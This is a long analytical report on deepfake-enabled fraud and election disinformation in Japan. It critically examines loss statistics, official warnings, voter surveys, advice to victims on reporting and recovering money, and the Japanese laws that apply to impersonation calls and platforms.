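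At the rate The Japan Times used in 2025, about ¥151 to the dollar, the ¥324.11 billion is $2.15 billion and the investment fraud losses are $845 million. These figures aren't comparable with Surfshark's worldwide $2.52 billion, because Surfshark selects cases by the technology used, while the police sort them by how the criminal approached the victim. The official definition of social media investment fraud, as Tottori Prefecture reproduces it, covers criminals who win a person's trust through repeated contact without meeting and then take money on the pretext of an investment. AI is not part of the definition. Kanagawa Prefectural Police describe false advertisements that misuse celebrities' names or photographs, which can be made with ordinary photographs.

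Adding the two totals would count some money twice. If a man in Osaka lost ¥10 million after watching a fake video of a famous investor, the police statistics would include the loss, and so would Surfshark's total if a newspaper reported the sum and one of the databases picked up the article. Ranking the totals would also be misleading, because their relative size mostly reflects how they were collected. The police figure includes almost every loss that a Japanese victim reported, while Surfshark's includes only the few that became news.

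Neither series measures how much Japan loses to deepfakes. A Cabinet Secretariat official told a Japanese government meeting on 7 August 2026 that losses to social media investment fraud had risen by about half in 2025 and that fraud through deepfake advertisements was spreading rapidly. He gave no amount for the deepfake fraud. The ¥127.47 billion covers all reported investment fraud that began on social media, so it is only an upper limit on AI-related losses in that category. The share that involved AI is unknown.

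### Too low or too high?

Surfshark's totals certainly leave out many real losses. Japan is not among the eight countries with the most deepfake incidents, so Surfshark has at most 62 Japanese incidents of every kind since 2020, while Japanese police recorded 9,538 cases of social media investment fraud in one year. Companies have reason to hide that they were deceived, and Resemble AI notes that corporate fraud often comes to light only through an insider. Some individuals don't report scams either, so police figures are also incomplete. In GASA's *New Study Reveals 63% of Southeast Asians Experienced Scams in Past Year*, a survey of 6,000 adults by an international anti-scam alliance, 18% had not reported the scam.

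Undisclosed losses don't prove that the true total is higher than the published one, because some of the published losses seem inflated. The Malaysian sum seems to be general scam losses, the Indonesian one is an estimate of what criminals might have taken, and part of the European one probably had no connection with deepfakes. Missing cases make the total too low and inflated ones make it too high, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The cases without a stated sum may also be smaller on average, since journalists seldom leave out a spectacular loss. Resemble AI nevertheless makes the common argument that the real toll is "likely far greater" than its $1.28 billion because more than 80% of incidents had no disclosed damage.

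Loss figures are also hard to check because they can change when victims get money back. An article about the Fideuram fraud could put the loss at €95 million or €36 million, depending on when the journalist wrote it.

The figures in Resemble AI's own report also don't add up. It lists documented losses of $1.34 billion from consumer fraud and $74.9 million from corporate fraud, which come to more than $1.41 billion, but gives a total of $1.28 billion. Overlapping categories or a late correction might explain the difference, but the figures aren't reliable enough to quote to three digits.

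Nearly every company in this chain benefits when people worry about deepfakes. Surfshark's press release on the mid-2025 figures, which appears in DRJ's *Financial Losses from Deepfake-Related Fraud have Reached Almost $900 Million*, ends with a list of the company's products. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection. KnowBe4 repeated the spring figures on its blog, followed by an advertisement for training that uses deepfakes of the customer's managers.

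Surfshark's commercial interest is a reason to check its numbers, but it does not make them wrong. The company publishes its method and links to its data, and its quarterly losses let readers calculate the 23% fall for 2026. It also lowered its totals for the years before 2025, although that makes the later growth look steeper. Its commercial interest shows more in its choice of comparison. A company that wanted to reassure people could have led with the three consecutive quarters of decline in the same data.

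The case counts are more useful to a cautious reader than the sums, because one mistaken entry changes a count by only one but can change a sum by half a billion dollars. The counts show that the press reported many more deepfake incidents of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, and that investment scams have been the most common type of deepfake fraud since 2020. Well-documented cases, such as the $25 million loss in Hong Kong, show how much a single deepfake can cost a company. The annual totals are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. News articles since 2024 have linked deepfakes to losses of hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars a year. Anyone who quotes a more exact figure should give the date of the version, because the number for 2025 has more than doubled since January.

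## Judging the two warnings as advice to the public

A warning can contain sound advice even if its figures are poor, and can describe a crime accurately without making clear what people should do. It is most useful if it identifies a specific threat, recommends an action that works, comes from an informed source and suits its audience.

### What Surfshark told voters

Searches in English and Japanese found neither the text of Surfshark's February advisory nor a press report of it. Only its subject and the loss figures it cited are known. It may or may not have included practical advice, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking any.

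Other Surfshark publications give some idea of what the company usually recommends. In the January study that supplied the figures, Surfshark tells readers to "remain highly cautious and distrust online content", particularly when money is involved. In November, the company's chief security officer, Tomas Stamulis, gave the weak advice to look for visual flaws, but he also advised people to pause and "verify through a channel you trust", which is close to a call-back check.

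The best advice for voters came in October 2026 from Luís Costa, who leads Surfshark's research. He told people who are surprised by a video of a candidate to look for coverage of it in the established news first, and not to share it yet if they find none. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) quotes him at length. His advice would have been useful to Japanese voters in February, but there is no evidence that they received it.

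The advisory is not specific enough about the threat, because "deepfakes" covers everything from a fake minister on WeChat to a clip of dancing party leaders. Surfshark also knew little about deepfakes in Japanese elections. In its July 2025 election study, it found election deepfakes in only two of the countries ranked 11th to 20th by population, Turkey and Germany. Japan is in that group, so the company had recorded no Japanese cases about six months before it warned Japanese voters.

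Surfshark's October 2026 update covers the period of the Japanese election but attributes 80% of Asian incidents to India, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia. Those four had 55 incidents together, which leaves about 14 for the rest of Asia. Several fakes from the Japanese campaign made the news, so Surfshark may well be missing reports in Japanese.

The advisory is better suited to its audience as savers than as voters. Most of the 2025 losses in the January study came from fake celebrities promoting investments, and Japan has a serious problem with social media investment fraud. A warning about that fraud would be useful to Japanese adults whether or not they were about to vote.

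### Koizumi's warning and three others from the government

Koizumi's warning was much more specific than Surfshark's. Someone who remembered it would be suspicious as soon as a "secretary" called on WeChat, before the fake minister appeared. Koizumi was also the best source on the point that mattered most to recipients, since he knew he had not made the calls.

It is less clear what he told people to do. The OECD summary mentions "public caution" but no instruction, such as to hang up and call the ministry. His audience was also hard to reach, because some Chinese residents who use WeChat may not follow Japanese political news. There is no known Chinese version of the warning.

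Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara gave better practical advice on 7 January. After describing the fake YouTube video that used his press conference, he gave a general rule: "Any claim guaranteeing a profit is fraudulent from the start." The video has since disappeared from YouTube, so describing it no longer protects anyone, but the rule still applies to new scams. It only covers investments, though, and a fraudster can avoid it by promising a likely profit instead of a certain one. Kihara also urged anyone with the slightest doubt to contact the police immediately. That helps people who are already suspicious, whereas the rule can make a trusting person suspicious.

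The prime minister's office gave weaker advice on 28 January. In *Japan Prime Minister's Office Warns of Fake Websites*, an official tells people to stop browsing suspicious websites and not to enter personal information, but someone taken in by a good imitation does not find it suspicious. The office's notice from seven weeks earlier, *Caution on fraudulent websites of the Prime Minister's Office* (2025), was better because it told visitors to check that the address was "kantei.go.jp", which people can do without suspecting anything. The December notice also mentioned malware, which can infect a computer even if the visitor types nothing.

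Communications Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi gave the government's closest equivalent to Surfshark's advisory. When he asked platforms to act on false election information, he also urged voters to "verify information rather than accepting it at face value". This is sensible advice, but it doesn't include how to verify the information.

| Warning | Threat | Advice | What the source could know | Audience |
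|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kihara, 7 January | A fake investment video on YouTube | Treat any guaranteed profit as fraud and contact the police if in doubt | He had not endorsed the investment | Anyone with savings |
| Hayashi, January | False election information | Verify information | General information available to his ministry | Voters |
| Prime minister's office, 28 January | Fake copies of its website | Leave suspicious sites and enter no personal information | The sites were not its own | Visitors to government websites |
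| Koizumi, late January | WeChat calls from a false secretary and a fake minister | No known instruction | He had not made the calls | WeChat users, mostly Chinese residents |
| Surfshark, February | Deepfakes in general | Unknown | Press reports from many countries | Japanese voters |

Kihara's warning is the best of the five because it combines a real case with a rule that applies to other cases. Koizumi's would be as good with one more sentence telling people to call the ministry on a number they found themselves.

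### From fraud losses to votes

Surfshark used figures on fraud losses to warn people about an election. A fake can affect the result only if enough voters see it, believe it and change their vote because of it. Total losses don't measure any of this, or even how many people were deceived, because one employee can lose a company $25 million, while a political fake can fool a million people without adding to the total.

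Deceiving someone into paying is also quite different from changing their vote. Fraudsters may work on a single victim for hours, using people posing as staff, threats and orders to keep quiet. Someone scrolling past a political clip is under no such pressure, but they also risk no money by believing it, so they may be less careful. The technology's success in fraud therefore doesn't show whether it would be more or less successful in an election.

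Judging by Surfshark's own data, fraud losses seem to be a poor guide to the threat to elections, because the two have not risen together. The company now puts losses in 2025 at 7.5 times those in 2024. But according to Gibson, its researchers recorded between 52 and 74 election deepfake campaigns a year from 2024 onward, so the highest year had at most about 40% more than the lowest. Election deepfakes also usually spread through different channels from fraud. Social media accounted for 84% of the election incidents with an identifiable channel, and news and broadcast media for 11%. Messaging apps, phone calls and websites made up the rest, so an election deepfake delivered by WeChat call would be very unusual.

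The best-known claim that a deepfake decided an election concerns Slovakia in 2023. A recording that supposedly captured a discussion of election fraud spread shortly before the vote, and a pro-Russian candidate won. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) disputes this simple account and points to other reasons why Slovak voters were especially susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation. The election result alone does not show how many people changed their vote because of the recording.

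*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that AI was used less than researchers had expected to make people believe in invented events during the 2024 elections, though with several important exceptions. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 133 deepfakes in 30 countries and reports a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since fall 2023. It adds that many of the fakes, especially the images, were not necessarily believable and their impact was uncertain. So political deepfakes are common, but there is much less evidence that they change election results.

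Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University surveyed 1,793 voters in Japan online between election night and 10 February. About half (921) had seen or heard at least one of five claims confirmed to be false, and about 80% of those people thought it was true, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). That is roughly 740 people, or 41% of the whole sample.

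This result is worrying, and it is a far better basis for a warning to voters than fraud losses. But false information can be made without AI, and people can believe a false claim without changing their vote. The LDP's landslide also makes it less likely that any fake decided the overall result, although a small shift in votes can change the outcome in a close district.

Ogasawara's finding that 51% of voters had come across false information could easily be confused with a similar figure for belief in it. During the campaign, The Decoder cited Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan in reporting that 51.5% of survey respondents believed fake news to be true. That figure probably comes from *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* ("Research on false information, fact-checking and public education") by Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2024), published in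 April 2024, almost two years before the vote.

### The fakes in the campaign

The largest study of the campaign's online material comes from GMO Brand Security, which protects companies against impersonation, and the AI company NABLAS. They searched X, TikTok and Facebook from 27 January to 7 February for 1,391 election keywords, including the names of parties and candidates. They found 3,518,661 items, including reposts and quotations, so there were far fewer different videos and pictures. They then checked for visible watermarks and metadata (hidden information in a file about when and how it was made), and used AI to look for signs of generated content.

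GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) ("Social media research report on the February 2026 lower house election") found no marked increase in AI fakes during the campaign. Many fakes could have gone undetected, because the report also concluded that outsiders cannot reliably identify them with current technology. Platforms reprocess uploaded files and often strip out the metadata. That left visible watermarks as the most accurate sign, but anyone who wants to deceive voters can crop a watermark out or use a program that doesn't add one. The study also left out YouTube, where the AI-generated grandmothers appeared.

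A more alarming figure in the same report is that the proportion of AI-generated images and videos, as measured by watermarks, rose by a factor of up to 1.46. The researchers compared every pair of dates in the period and chose the pair with the largest relative increase. Almost any series that goes up and down will show an increase between some pair of dates, so the figure is a maximum and not the trend over the whole campaign. The researchers also found that posts with AI-generated images or video tended to spread more easily on X and Facebook.

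In one case, somebody used AI to fabricate street interviews in which passers-by supported a candidate. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* puts the audience in the millions and mentions warnings from fact-checkers, though this summary is also AI-generated. Such a fake is harder to check than a fake video of a politician, because the people in it are anonymous and nobody can ask them whether they said it. It also misleads viewers about how popular a candidate is, rather than about what he said.

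Besides the 400 or so China-linked accounts in the OECD monitor, a US foundation reported Chinese social media activity around elections in several countries, including Japan. Takaichi's office said it knew of suspicious foreign activity and considered it a threat to national security. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the foundation's findings baseless, according to Fine Day Radio's *US foundation reports Chinese social media campaign targeting elections worldwide*. On 25 February, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted the use of its models in a Chinese influence operation against the prime minister, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). These three reports may describe the same operation or separate ones. None of them measures how many votes the material changed.

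Japan has had a domestic scandal of this kind too. Solano (2026), in *Gerra zikin digitala oldarka Japoniako politikan* ("A digital dirty war charges into Japanese politics"), writes that the country had long escaped the disinformation campaigns that upset elections in the United States and Europe. One disputed allegation is that AI-made videos attacked Koizumi during the 2025 LDP leadership race, which he lost to Takaichi. In July 2026 her secretary, Tsuyoshi Kinoshita, denied in a written statement to parliament that he had made or spread defamatory videos about her rivals. The denial, as reported in Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi's Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026), concerns her rivals in general and does not mention Koizumi or AI. Kinoshita acknowledged an online meeting with a man who claimed to have helped make such videos, but said he had not asked for any. Junya Ogawa,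 leader of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance, said the scandal was far from over and called for Kinoshita to answer questions in parliament. The scandal has no known connection with the WeChat calls.

### The claim of 3.8 billion people

Surfshark headlined its July 2025 study "election-related deepfakes reached 3.8B people". The figure is the combined population of the 38 countries where the company had found at least one report of an election deepfake, so it includes babies and people who never heard about the fakes.

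The method's count can be far larger than the real audience. The fake Biden call went to thousands of voters in New Hampshire, but the method counts more than 300 million Americans. India alone adds over 1.4 billion people, more than a third of the total.

The regional results have the same problem. Surfshark reported that 78% of North America's population had experienced an election deepfake, although only 13% of the region's countries had an incident. The United States and Mexico together have a little over three quarters of North America's people, so the 78% is very probably the entire population of those two countries.

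The study's wording is more careful further down, where it refers to a "combined population" and to people whom deepfakes "could potentially influence". Gibson also uses "combined population" for the October 2026 figure of 4.2 billion people in 46 countries. That update's count of 235 incidents since 2020 is a better measure, but it depends on press coverage, which may help explain why the United States has 87 of them.

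### Do warnings make people doubt genuine material?

A good warning should make people more suspicious of fakes without making them much more suspicious of everything else. Experiments suggest that general warnings often fail to do this. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) showed Americans true and false news headlines. A general warning about misleading articles slightly reduced belief in the false headlines but also reduced belief in the true ones. Labels on individual false headlines reduced belief in them more than the general warning did.

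The closest test of a warning like Surfshark's is *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow. In two survey experiments, they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and no better at identifying manipulated ones.

Both experiments took place in the United States and used fakes older than today's, so the size of the effect in Japan is unknown. The direction of the effect is consistent with Müller and Choong's online voice game, in which players doubted genuine clips more often than players had in 2021. The game included no warning, but its players had presumably heard a good deal about deepfakes since 2021.

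How much this matters depends on how common fakes are. Suppose, using invented rates, that a warning leads people to reject an extra 10% of the fakes they see and an extra 4% of the genuine clips. If 50 of 1,000 political clips are fake, people reject 5 more fakes but also 38 more genuine clips. The warning would stop more fakes than genuine clips only if more than about 29% of all clips were fake.

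The same warning is better advice for unexpected calls from ministers. In the earlier example of 10,000 such calls, of which only 100 were genuine, it would lead people to reject 990 more fake calls and only 4 more genuine ones. Rejecting a genuine call also does less harm, because a real minister can call again through his office, while a voter who dismisses true news about a candidate may never learn that it was true.

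In its January study, Surfshark advised people to distrust online content as a protection against fraud. That is reasonable when a stranger asks for money, but it is a poor way to follow an election, because most of the political news a voter would then doubt is genuine.

### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt can also benefit dishonest politicians. When people know that fakes are common, a liar can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage in a 2019 article on deepfakes. They warned that teaching the public that video can be faked makes false denials more plausible.

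The Decoder cites Donald Trump's false claim that photographs of a rally for his opponent Kamala Harris were AI-generated. It also describes a candidate in Japan's February election who posted footage of a large crowd at his rally, which the chatbot Grok wrongly labeled as AI-generated. The Japanese case isn't strictly an example of the liar's dividend, because no politician lied. But the damage to the candidate was similar, and an opponent could have used Grok's answer to dismiss the footage.

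Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Politicians who falsely called a report of a scandal misinformation gained some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available. Denying a real video may be more effective now that voters know anyone can make a convincing fake on a phone.

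A narrow warning is less useful to someone who wants to dismiss a real recording as fake. Koizumi's warning gave people a reason to doubt WeChat calls in his name, but not footage of his press conferences or recordings of other politicians. A warning that any video may be fake gives every politician caught on camera an excuse, especially in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time to prove a recording genuine.

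### The case for a broad warning

Specific warnings usually come after the fraud has begun, and they lose their value when the criminals change the story. Someone who had learned only about the fake Kihara video would not have been prepared for the WeChat call, and no government can issue a warning for every politician and every app.

Fraud and political deception also overlap more than their different motives suggest. During Canada's 2025 federal election, a network of Facebook pages ran advertisements with deepfaked political content. The network grew from just over 40 known pages to 83 within a week, according to *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues. A Canadian who saw one of these advertisements could be both misled about a politician and drawn into a scam.

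AFP's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on Facebook and Instagram. Their advertisements used deepfakes of politicians, including Trump, to offer nonexistent government benefits, often to older people. An earlier study by the security company Recorded Future (2024) examined 82 deepfakes of public figures from 38 countries and found that scammers were exploiting media attention on elections. Stockwell also counts financial scams among the misuses of AI around elections in 2025. It was therefore reasonable for Surfshark to mention fraud to voters, but it was a mistake to use fraud losses as if they measured a danger to the vote.

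The strongest argument for a broad warning is that one habit protects against both kinds of fake. A person can look for confirmation elsewhere instead of studying the face or voice. CTRL-F, a Canadian school program, teaches this to students aged 11 to 18 as "lateral reading", which means opening a new browser tab and searching for information about a source or claim. Its entry in a collection of international practices published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications refers to extensive evidence that the skill greatly improves students' ability to judge online information. The entry promotes the program, so "greatly" may be an overstatement, but unlike a plain warning to be careful, the method gives students a way to confirm true claims as well as reject false ones.

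Public videos and private calls still need different checks. Voters can check a public video of a candidate by looking for news coverage, as Costa advises, by looking at the party's official website, or by waiting for a fact-checker. Few of them can phone a party leader to ask about a clip on X. News coverage doesn't help someone who has just received a private call, because no newspaper will have reported it yet, but a call-back check does. The fake Biden call was both a political fake and a telephone call, and the best response was to ring the local election office.

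A broad warning could cover all this by telling Japanese voters to call the office on a number they found themselves before paying anyone or giving out personal information, and to look for a surprising political video in the established news before sharing it. The warning would not need a figure for worldwide losses, and it would give people no reason to doubt a video that the news had already confirmed.

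## Reporting the fraud and what Japanese authorities can do

Anyone in Japan who gets a call like the ones in Koizumi's name should contact, in this order:

1. The police, on #9110 for advice or 110 in an emergency.
2. The bank, if they have sent money or given out account details.
3. The platform that carried the call, in this case WeChat.
4. The office of the person the caller impersonated.

A victim who has just sent money should call the police and the bank within minutes of each other. A second person can make one of the calls.

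### The police and the bank

Calls to #9110 reach the police consultation desk of the caller's prefecture. In Shimane, the duty desk at police headquarters takes these calls at night and on weekends and holidays, according to a fraud prevention handbook from the Shimane Prefectural Police. Some other prefectures answer only during office hours. The emergency number, 110, is the right choice if someone is on the way to collect cash or if the victim has just made a transfer. The handbook also lists 188, a consumer hotline that connects callers to a nearby advice center, which can help with a disputed payment but cannot investigate a crime.

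Calling the police before the bank may get a suspect account suspended sooner. A shinkin bank, a type of Japanese cooperative bank, explained in a 2008 notice that it suspends a suspect account immediately if the police, a lawyer or a public body such as a consumer center reports it. If the victim reports the account, the bank first confirms the transfer, checks the account's activity and considers whether it can reach the account holder. A victim who can't get through to the police should still call the bank at once.

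The most important bank to contact is the one that received the money, because it holds the account. In its guide for victims, another Japanese lender advises contacting the police and the receiving bank and asking for the account to be suspended. Victims should also tell their own bank, especially if the money went abroad, because it can ask the foreign bank to return the transfer.

Victims should also be ready for a second fraud, in which someone poses as a police officer. A leaflet from the Hiroshima Prefectural Police states that officers never contact people through social media or video calls and never ask them to transfer money, so anyone who contacts a victim on WeChat about the report and claims to be an officer is also an impostor.

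### WeChat and the minister's office

WeChat users can report an account from within the chat. This may get the account closed, which protects the next target, but it does not recover any money. Users should take screenshots first, then report the account, and then block it.

Telling the minister's office matters even if the recipient paid nothing. Crosetto found out about the fraud in his name because a friend asked him about an odd call, and he could then warn others. The office may also be hearing from several recipients and can pass their reports to the police together.

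### How soon a transfer must be reported

Japanese law sets no deadline for asking a bank to freeze an account, but the request has to arrive before the criminals empty it. According to a Cabinet Secretariat slide on investment and romance fraud, they repeatedly move money between accounts by online banking and convert it to cryptocurrency, so recovery is already difficult by the time the police learn of the crime. The chance of recovery is fair if the victim reports within minutes and much lower by the next morning. Although Milan prosecutors found Moratti's money days after he sent it, other victims can't count on that.

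Act No. 133 of 2007, in force since June 2008, lets victims claim money left in accounts that criminals used. It covers fraud in which the victim paid by bank transfer, and it extends to accounts the money was later moved to, according to an outline by the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator. It doesn't cover cash handed to a collector or cryptocurrency the victim sent directly. It also doesn't give Japanese banks any power over accounts in Hong Kong or the Netherlands.

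After freezing the account, the bank asks the Deposit Insurance Corporation of Japan to publish a notice about it on the corporation's website. The account holder then has at least 60 days to object. The regulator's flow chart shows that an objection sends the case to the ordinary courts. If nobody objects, the holder loses the right to the money, a second notice appears and victims have at least 30 days to claim. Payment therefore takes at least 90 days. Victims have to watch for the second notice so they don't miss the claim deadline.

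Victims can recover only what was in the account when the bank froze it. According to a shinkin bank's summary of the law, neither the state nor the bank makes up the rest. If several people paid into the same account, they share the balance in proportion to what each sent. For example, if one victim sent ¥6 million and another ¥3 million, and ¥1.5 million was left, the first would get ¥1 million and the second ¥500,000. Accounts with less than ¥1,000 are excluded.

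The Financial Services Agency has been pressing banks to question customers about suspicious transactions and to speed up freezes, according to one of its presentations. A customer sending money to a minister's "secretary" may find the questions irritating, but they could be the last chance to stop the payment.

### What to keep

According to Japan Post Bank's checklist for claimants, a claim must include identification and a copy of either the transfer receipt or the passbook page showing the payment. The amount claimed must match the document and exclude the transfer fee.

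The WeChat ID is more useful to the police than the display name, which the user can change at any time. Recipients should also write down as soon as possible what the callers said, especially any mention of money, because whether the call was attempted fraud can depend on whether the callers asked for payment.

Someone who refused to pay should still report any bank account number the callers gave. A tip from the police leads to an immediate suspension of the account, so reporting the number could save another victim's money.

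### Fraud and attempted fraud

The OECD entry on the fake Koizumi calls mentions no request, so the known facts don't show whether the caller asked for money. The fake minister may have asked people to transfer money to an account that his secretary would give them, or he may only have greeted them, thanked them for their support and hung up.

Under Article 246 of Japan's Penal Code, a person commits fraud by intentionally deceiving someone into a mistaken belief that causes the victim to hand over property to the criminal or a third party. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 20 years for an organized group under a separate law.

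None of these elements depends on AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that the caller was not Koizumi, which he can confirm himself. They would not need to show how the criminals produced his face, so the doubt about whether the calls were deepfakes would hardly matter in a fraud trial.

If the woman pays the ¥3 million, the fraud is complete. If she refuses, or recognizes the fake and plays along, it is attempted fraud, which is punishable under Article 250, though the court may reduce the sentence.

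A call that asks for nothing is harder to treat as attempted fraud, because an attempt requires the criminals to have begun carrying out the crime, and a friendly greeting may be only preparation. Japan's Supreme Court took a fairly broad view of when an attempt begins in a March 2018 ruling. A victim who had lost ¥1 million the day before received calls from a fake police officer, who advised withdrawing the remaining savings and said he was on his way. Before anyone had asked for the cash, police arrested the man who had come to collect it. The court held that this was already attempted fraud, because the lies were part of a plan to get the cash and brought the victim much closer to handing it over.

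A greeting from a fake Koizumi is much further from a payment than that. If police found a script in which the secretary asks for money the next day, prosecutors would have a weak argument for attempted fraud. Without such evidence, they would have no case.

Information generally doesn't count as property under fraud law, so a call that seeks information would fall under other laws. Tricking someone out of a login code in order to break into an account is an offense under the law on unauthorized computer access. Obtaining officially designated state secrets by deception can bring up to ten years in prison if the aim is, for example, to benefit a foreign country.

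### Posing as a minister

Falsely claiming a public post is a very minor offense in Japan, listed in Article 1 of the Minor Offenses Act alongside offenses such as jumping a queue. Prosecutors only have to prove the false claim, not that anyone believed it or lost anything, so the person posing as the minister commits the offense in both versions of the call.

The secretary's status is less clear. A minister's official secretary and a member of parliament's publicly funded secretaries hold public posts, but a politician's privately employed secretary does not. So a caller who says only "I'm Mr. Koizumi's secretary" may not have claimed a public post.

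The penalty is detention for less than 30 days or a fine of less than ¥10,000. Police can normally arrest someone for an offense this small only if the suspect has no fixed address or ignores a summons, and another country is unlikely to extradite anyone for it. If the fake Koizumi asked for nothing and had no interest in the election, this may be the only offense that clearly applies. Obstruction of business by deception would be a much less certain charge, because the callers deceived the recipients and not the ministry, but prosecutors might consider it, arguing that the calls forced the ministry to handle inquiries and issue a warning.

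### Election law

Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Act, which contains the best-known offense involving election falsehoods, makes it a crime to publish false information about a candidate in order to prevent their election. The maximum penalty is four years in prison. The information has to reach the public, so the offense probably doesn't cover a private call to one person.

Article 235-5 fits much better. It applies to anyone who communicates by mail, telephone or internet under a false name or status in order to get a candidate elected or defeated. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of ¥300,000. The message doesn't have to be public, and a WeChat video call should count as either a telephone or an internet communication. The article would plausibly cover a Japanese version of the fake Biden call.

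This offense is difficult to prove because it requires an intent to affect a vote. A caller who impersonates Koizumi to ask for ¥3 million is after money, even if he calls the payment a campaign donation. If the caller asks for nothing, prosecutors must still show that he meant to affect a vote, for example by praising or attacking a candidate, because calling during a campaign is not enough to prove that intent.

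| Offense | Main elements | Call asking for ¥3 million | Call asking for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A lie, a mistaken belief and a payment that results from it | Yes, if she pays | No |
| Attempted fraud | The criminals have begun to carry out the fraud | Yes, if she does not pay | Doubtful, even with evidence of a plan |
| Falsely claiming a public post | A false claim to hold the post | Yes | Yes |
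| False identity in election communications | A false name or status, used to get someone elected or defeated | Not if the aim is only money | Only if the aim is to affect a vote |

These laws apply to a call from abroad if the victim is deceived or pays in Japan. Finding the caller is a separate problem.

### Why the platform law does not reach the calls

The communications ministry based its request of 22 January 2026 on the Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025. The act's main duties concern posts that violate someone's rights, such as defamation, and it doesn't oblige platforms to delete everything false. Large platforms must decide quickly on deletion requests and tell the person who complained what they decided. The Star reported that violations can lead to penalties. These apply if a company disobeys a government order to comply, and the fine can reach ¥100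 million.

A platform that removes a post after a complaint is protected against claims from the person who posted it if that person does not object within seven days. For a candidate's complaint during an election, the period is two days.

In his January request, Communications Minister Hayashi appealed to the companies' "social responsibility" and said he was worried about slander against candidates, but he did not order them to remove anything.

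The law applies to communications meant for unspecified people, such as posts that anyone can come across. It does not cover a video call between two people, whichever company carries it. This limit is reasonable because the Japanese constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and a duty to look for fake ministers in private calls would mean monitoring everyone's conversations.

WeChat's operator also seems to be outside the strictest part of the law, which applies only to large services designated by the ministry. The first five companies, designated in April 2025, were Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X. One of the thresholds is 10 million people posting each month in Japan, many times the size of WeChat's main group of users there. The ministry may have designated WeChat's owner, Tencent, since then, but that would affect only WeChat's public features.

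The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications made a less prominent but more relevant request in April 2025. Its *Request for Measures against Phone and Impersonation Scams* (2025) asked telecommunications carriers to do more against scams by telephone, social media and email, citing a sharp increase in fraudulent international calls. Carriers can block or label suspicious telephone numbers, but they can do little about a WeChat call because it reaches them as encrypted internet traffic.

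### The election-law amendments of June 2026

Parliament amended the election law on 26 June to limit the spread of fake videos and abuse on social media. Platforms must take "necessary measures" to reduce the harm from false information and publish a yearly account of what they did. The changes should apply to the nationwide local elections in spring 2027.

There are no penalties, and the companies decide for themselves what is necessary. Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a communications ministry study group, criticized this in an interview with J-CAST News three days later, arguing that enforcement is impossible until the law sets a standard for what counts as false information. Without one, a platform could treat a video of one politician as fake and leave up a similar video of another, and foreign companies may interpret the duty differently from Japanese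 ones. He wants election commissions, police and platforms to work together.

Kawamura called the amendments something of a stopgap. He thought the approaching local elections had made it impossible to do nothing, while a detailed debate would have taken time and revived the fake-video allegations against Takaichi. His point about standards is more serious than the lack of penalties, because a fine for failing to remove "false information" would be hard to impose fairly without a definition of the term and would encourage platforms to delete true but disputed material.

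### The joint request of 7 August

The government's next step targeted fraud. On 7 August, a new council of ministries and agencies on impersonation advertising met for the first time. The same day, seven ministries and agencies, including the police and the financial regulator, wrote to Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026).

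The letters ask the companies to do three things about advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces or voices:

- Verify who the advertisers are, preferably by electronic means such as Japan's national identity card.
- Show users who paid for an advertisement and whether it was made mainly with generative AI.
- Act promptly on deletion requests from the authorities and from the Internet Hotline Center, which takes public reports of illegal content.

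The companies had to describe their measures by 16 October and have until 16 March 2027 to report results, including how many advertisements they removed, why, and how long it took. The letters state that they are administrative guidance, not a binding order. The reporting dates still make them stronger than the January request, because the government will have figures to compare.

The choice of companies follows police data. Among investment frauds that began with an advertisement in 2025, YouTube accounted for 27.1% of first contacts, Instagram for 16.3% and TikTok for 10.4%. The services named in the letters, which also include Facebook, LINE and X but not WeChat, together made up about two-thirds.

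Guidelines revised that week also clarify that an advertisement using a celebrity's name to present invented investment results may count as a forged electronic document under Article 161 of the Penal Code. This allows the hotline center to request its removal as illegal content. A National Police Agency slide from the council meeting adds that the center now has a dedicated form for such advertisements, and that police have been using a system to search YouTube for them since June. Someone who saw Koizumi's face in an investment advertisement could use that form. It would not help with a WeChat call, and a live video call is probably not a "document" under the law.

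The council may eventually produce binding rules. Its chairman, Wataru Sakata, told the meeting that the government also needed to work out what legislation was necessary, according to the official minutes. But the council deals with advertising, so a new law would probably not cover private calls either.

### Maezawa's case against Meta

Existing law requires little of platforms, as a Tokyo District Court ruling showed on 10 November 2026. The court rejected all the claims that Yusaku Maezawa, the billionaire founder of the online fashion retailer Zozo, had brought against Meta and its Japanese subsidiary over fake investment advertisements that used his name and face. Maezawa sued in May 2024, asking for ¥1 in damages and an order to stop the advertisements. He hoped a win would make it easier for defrauded people to sue.

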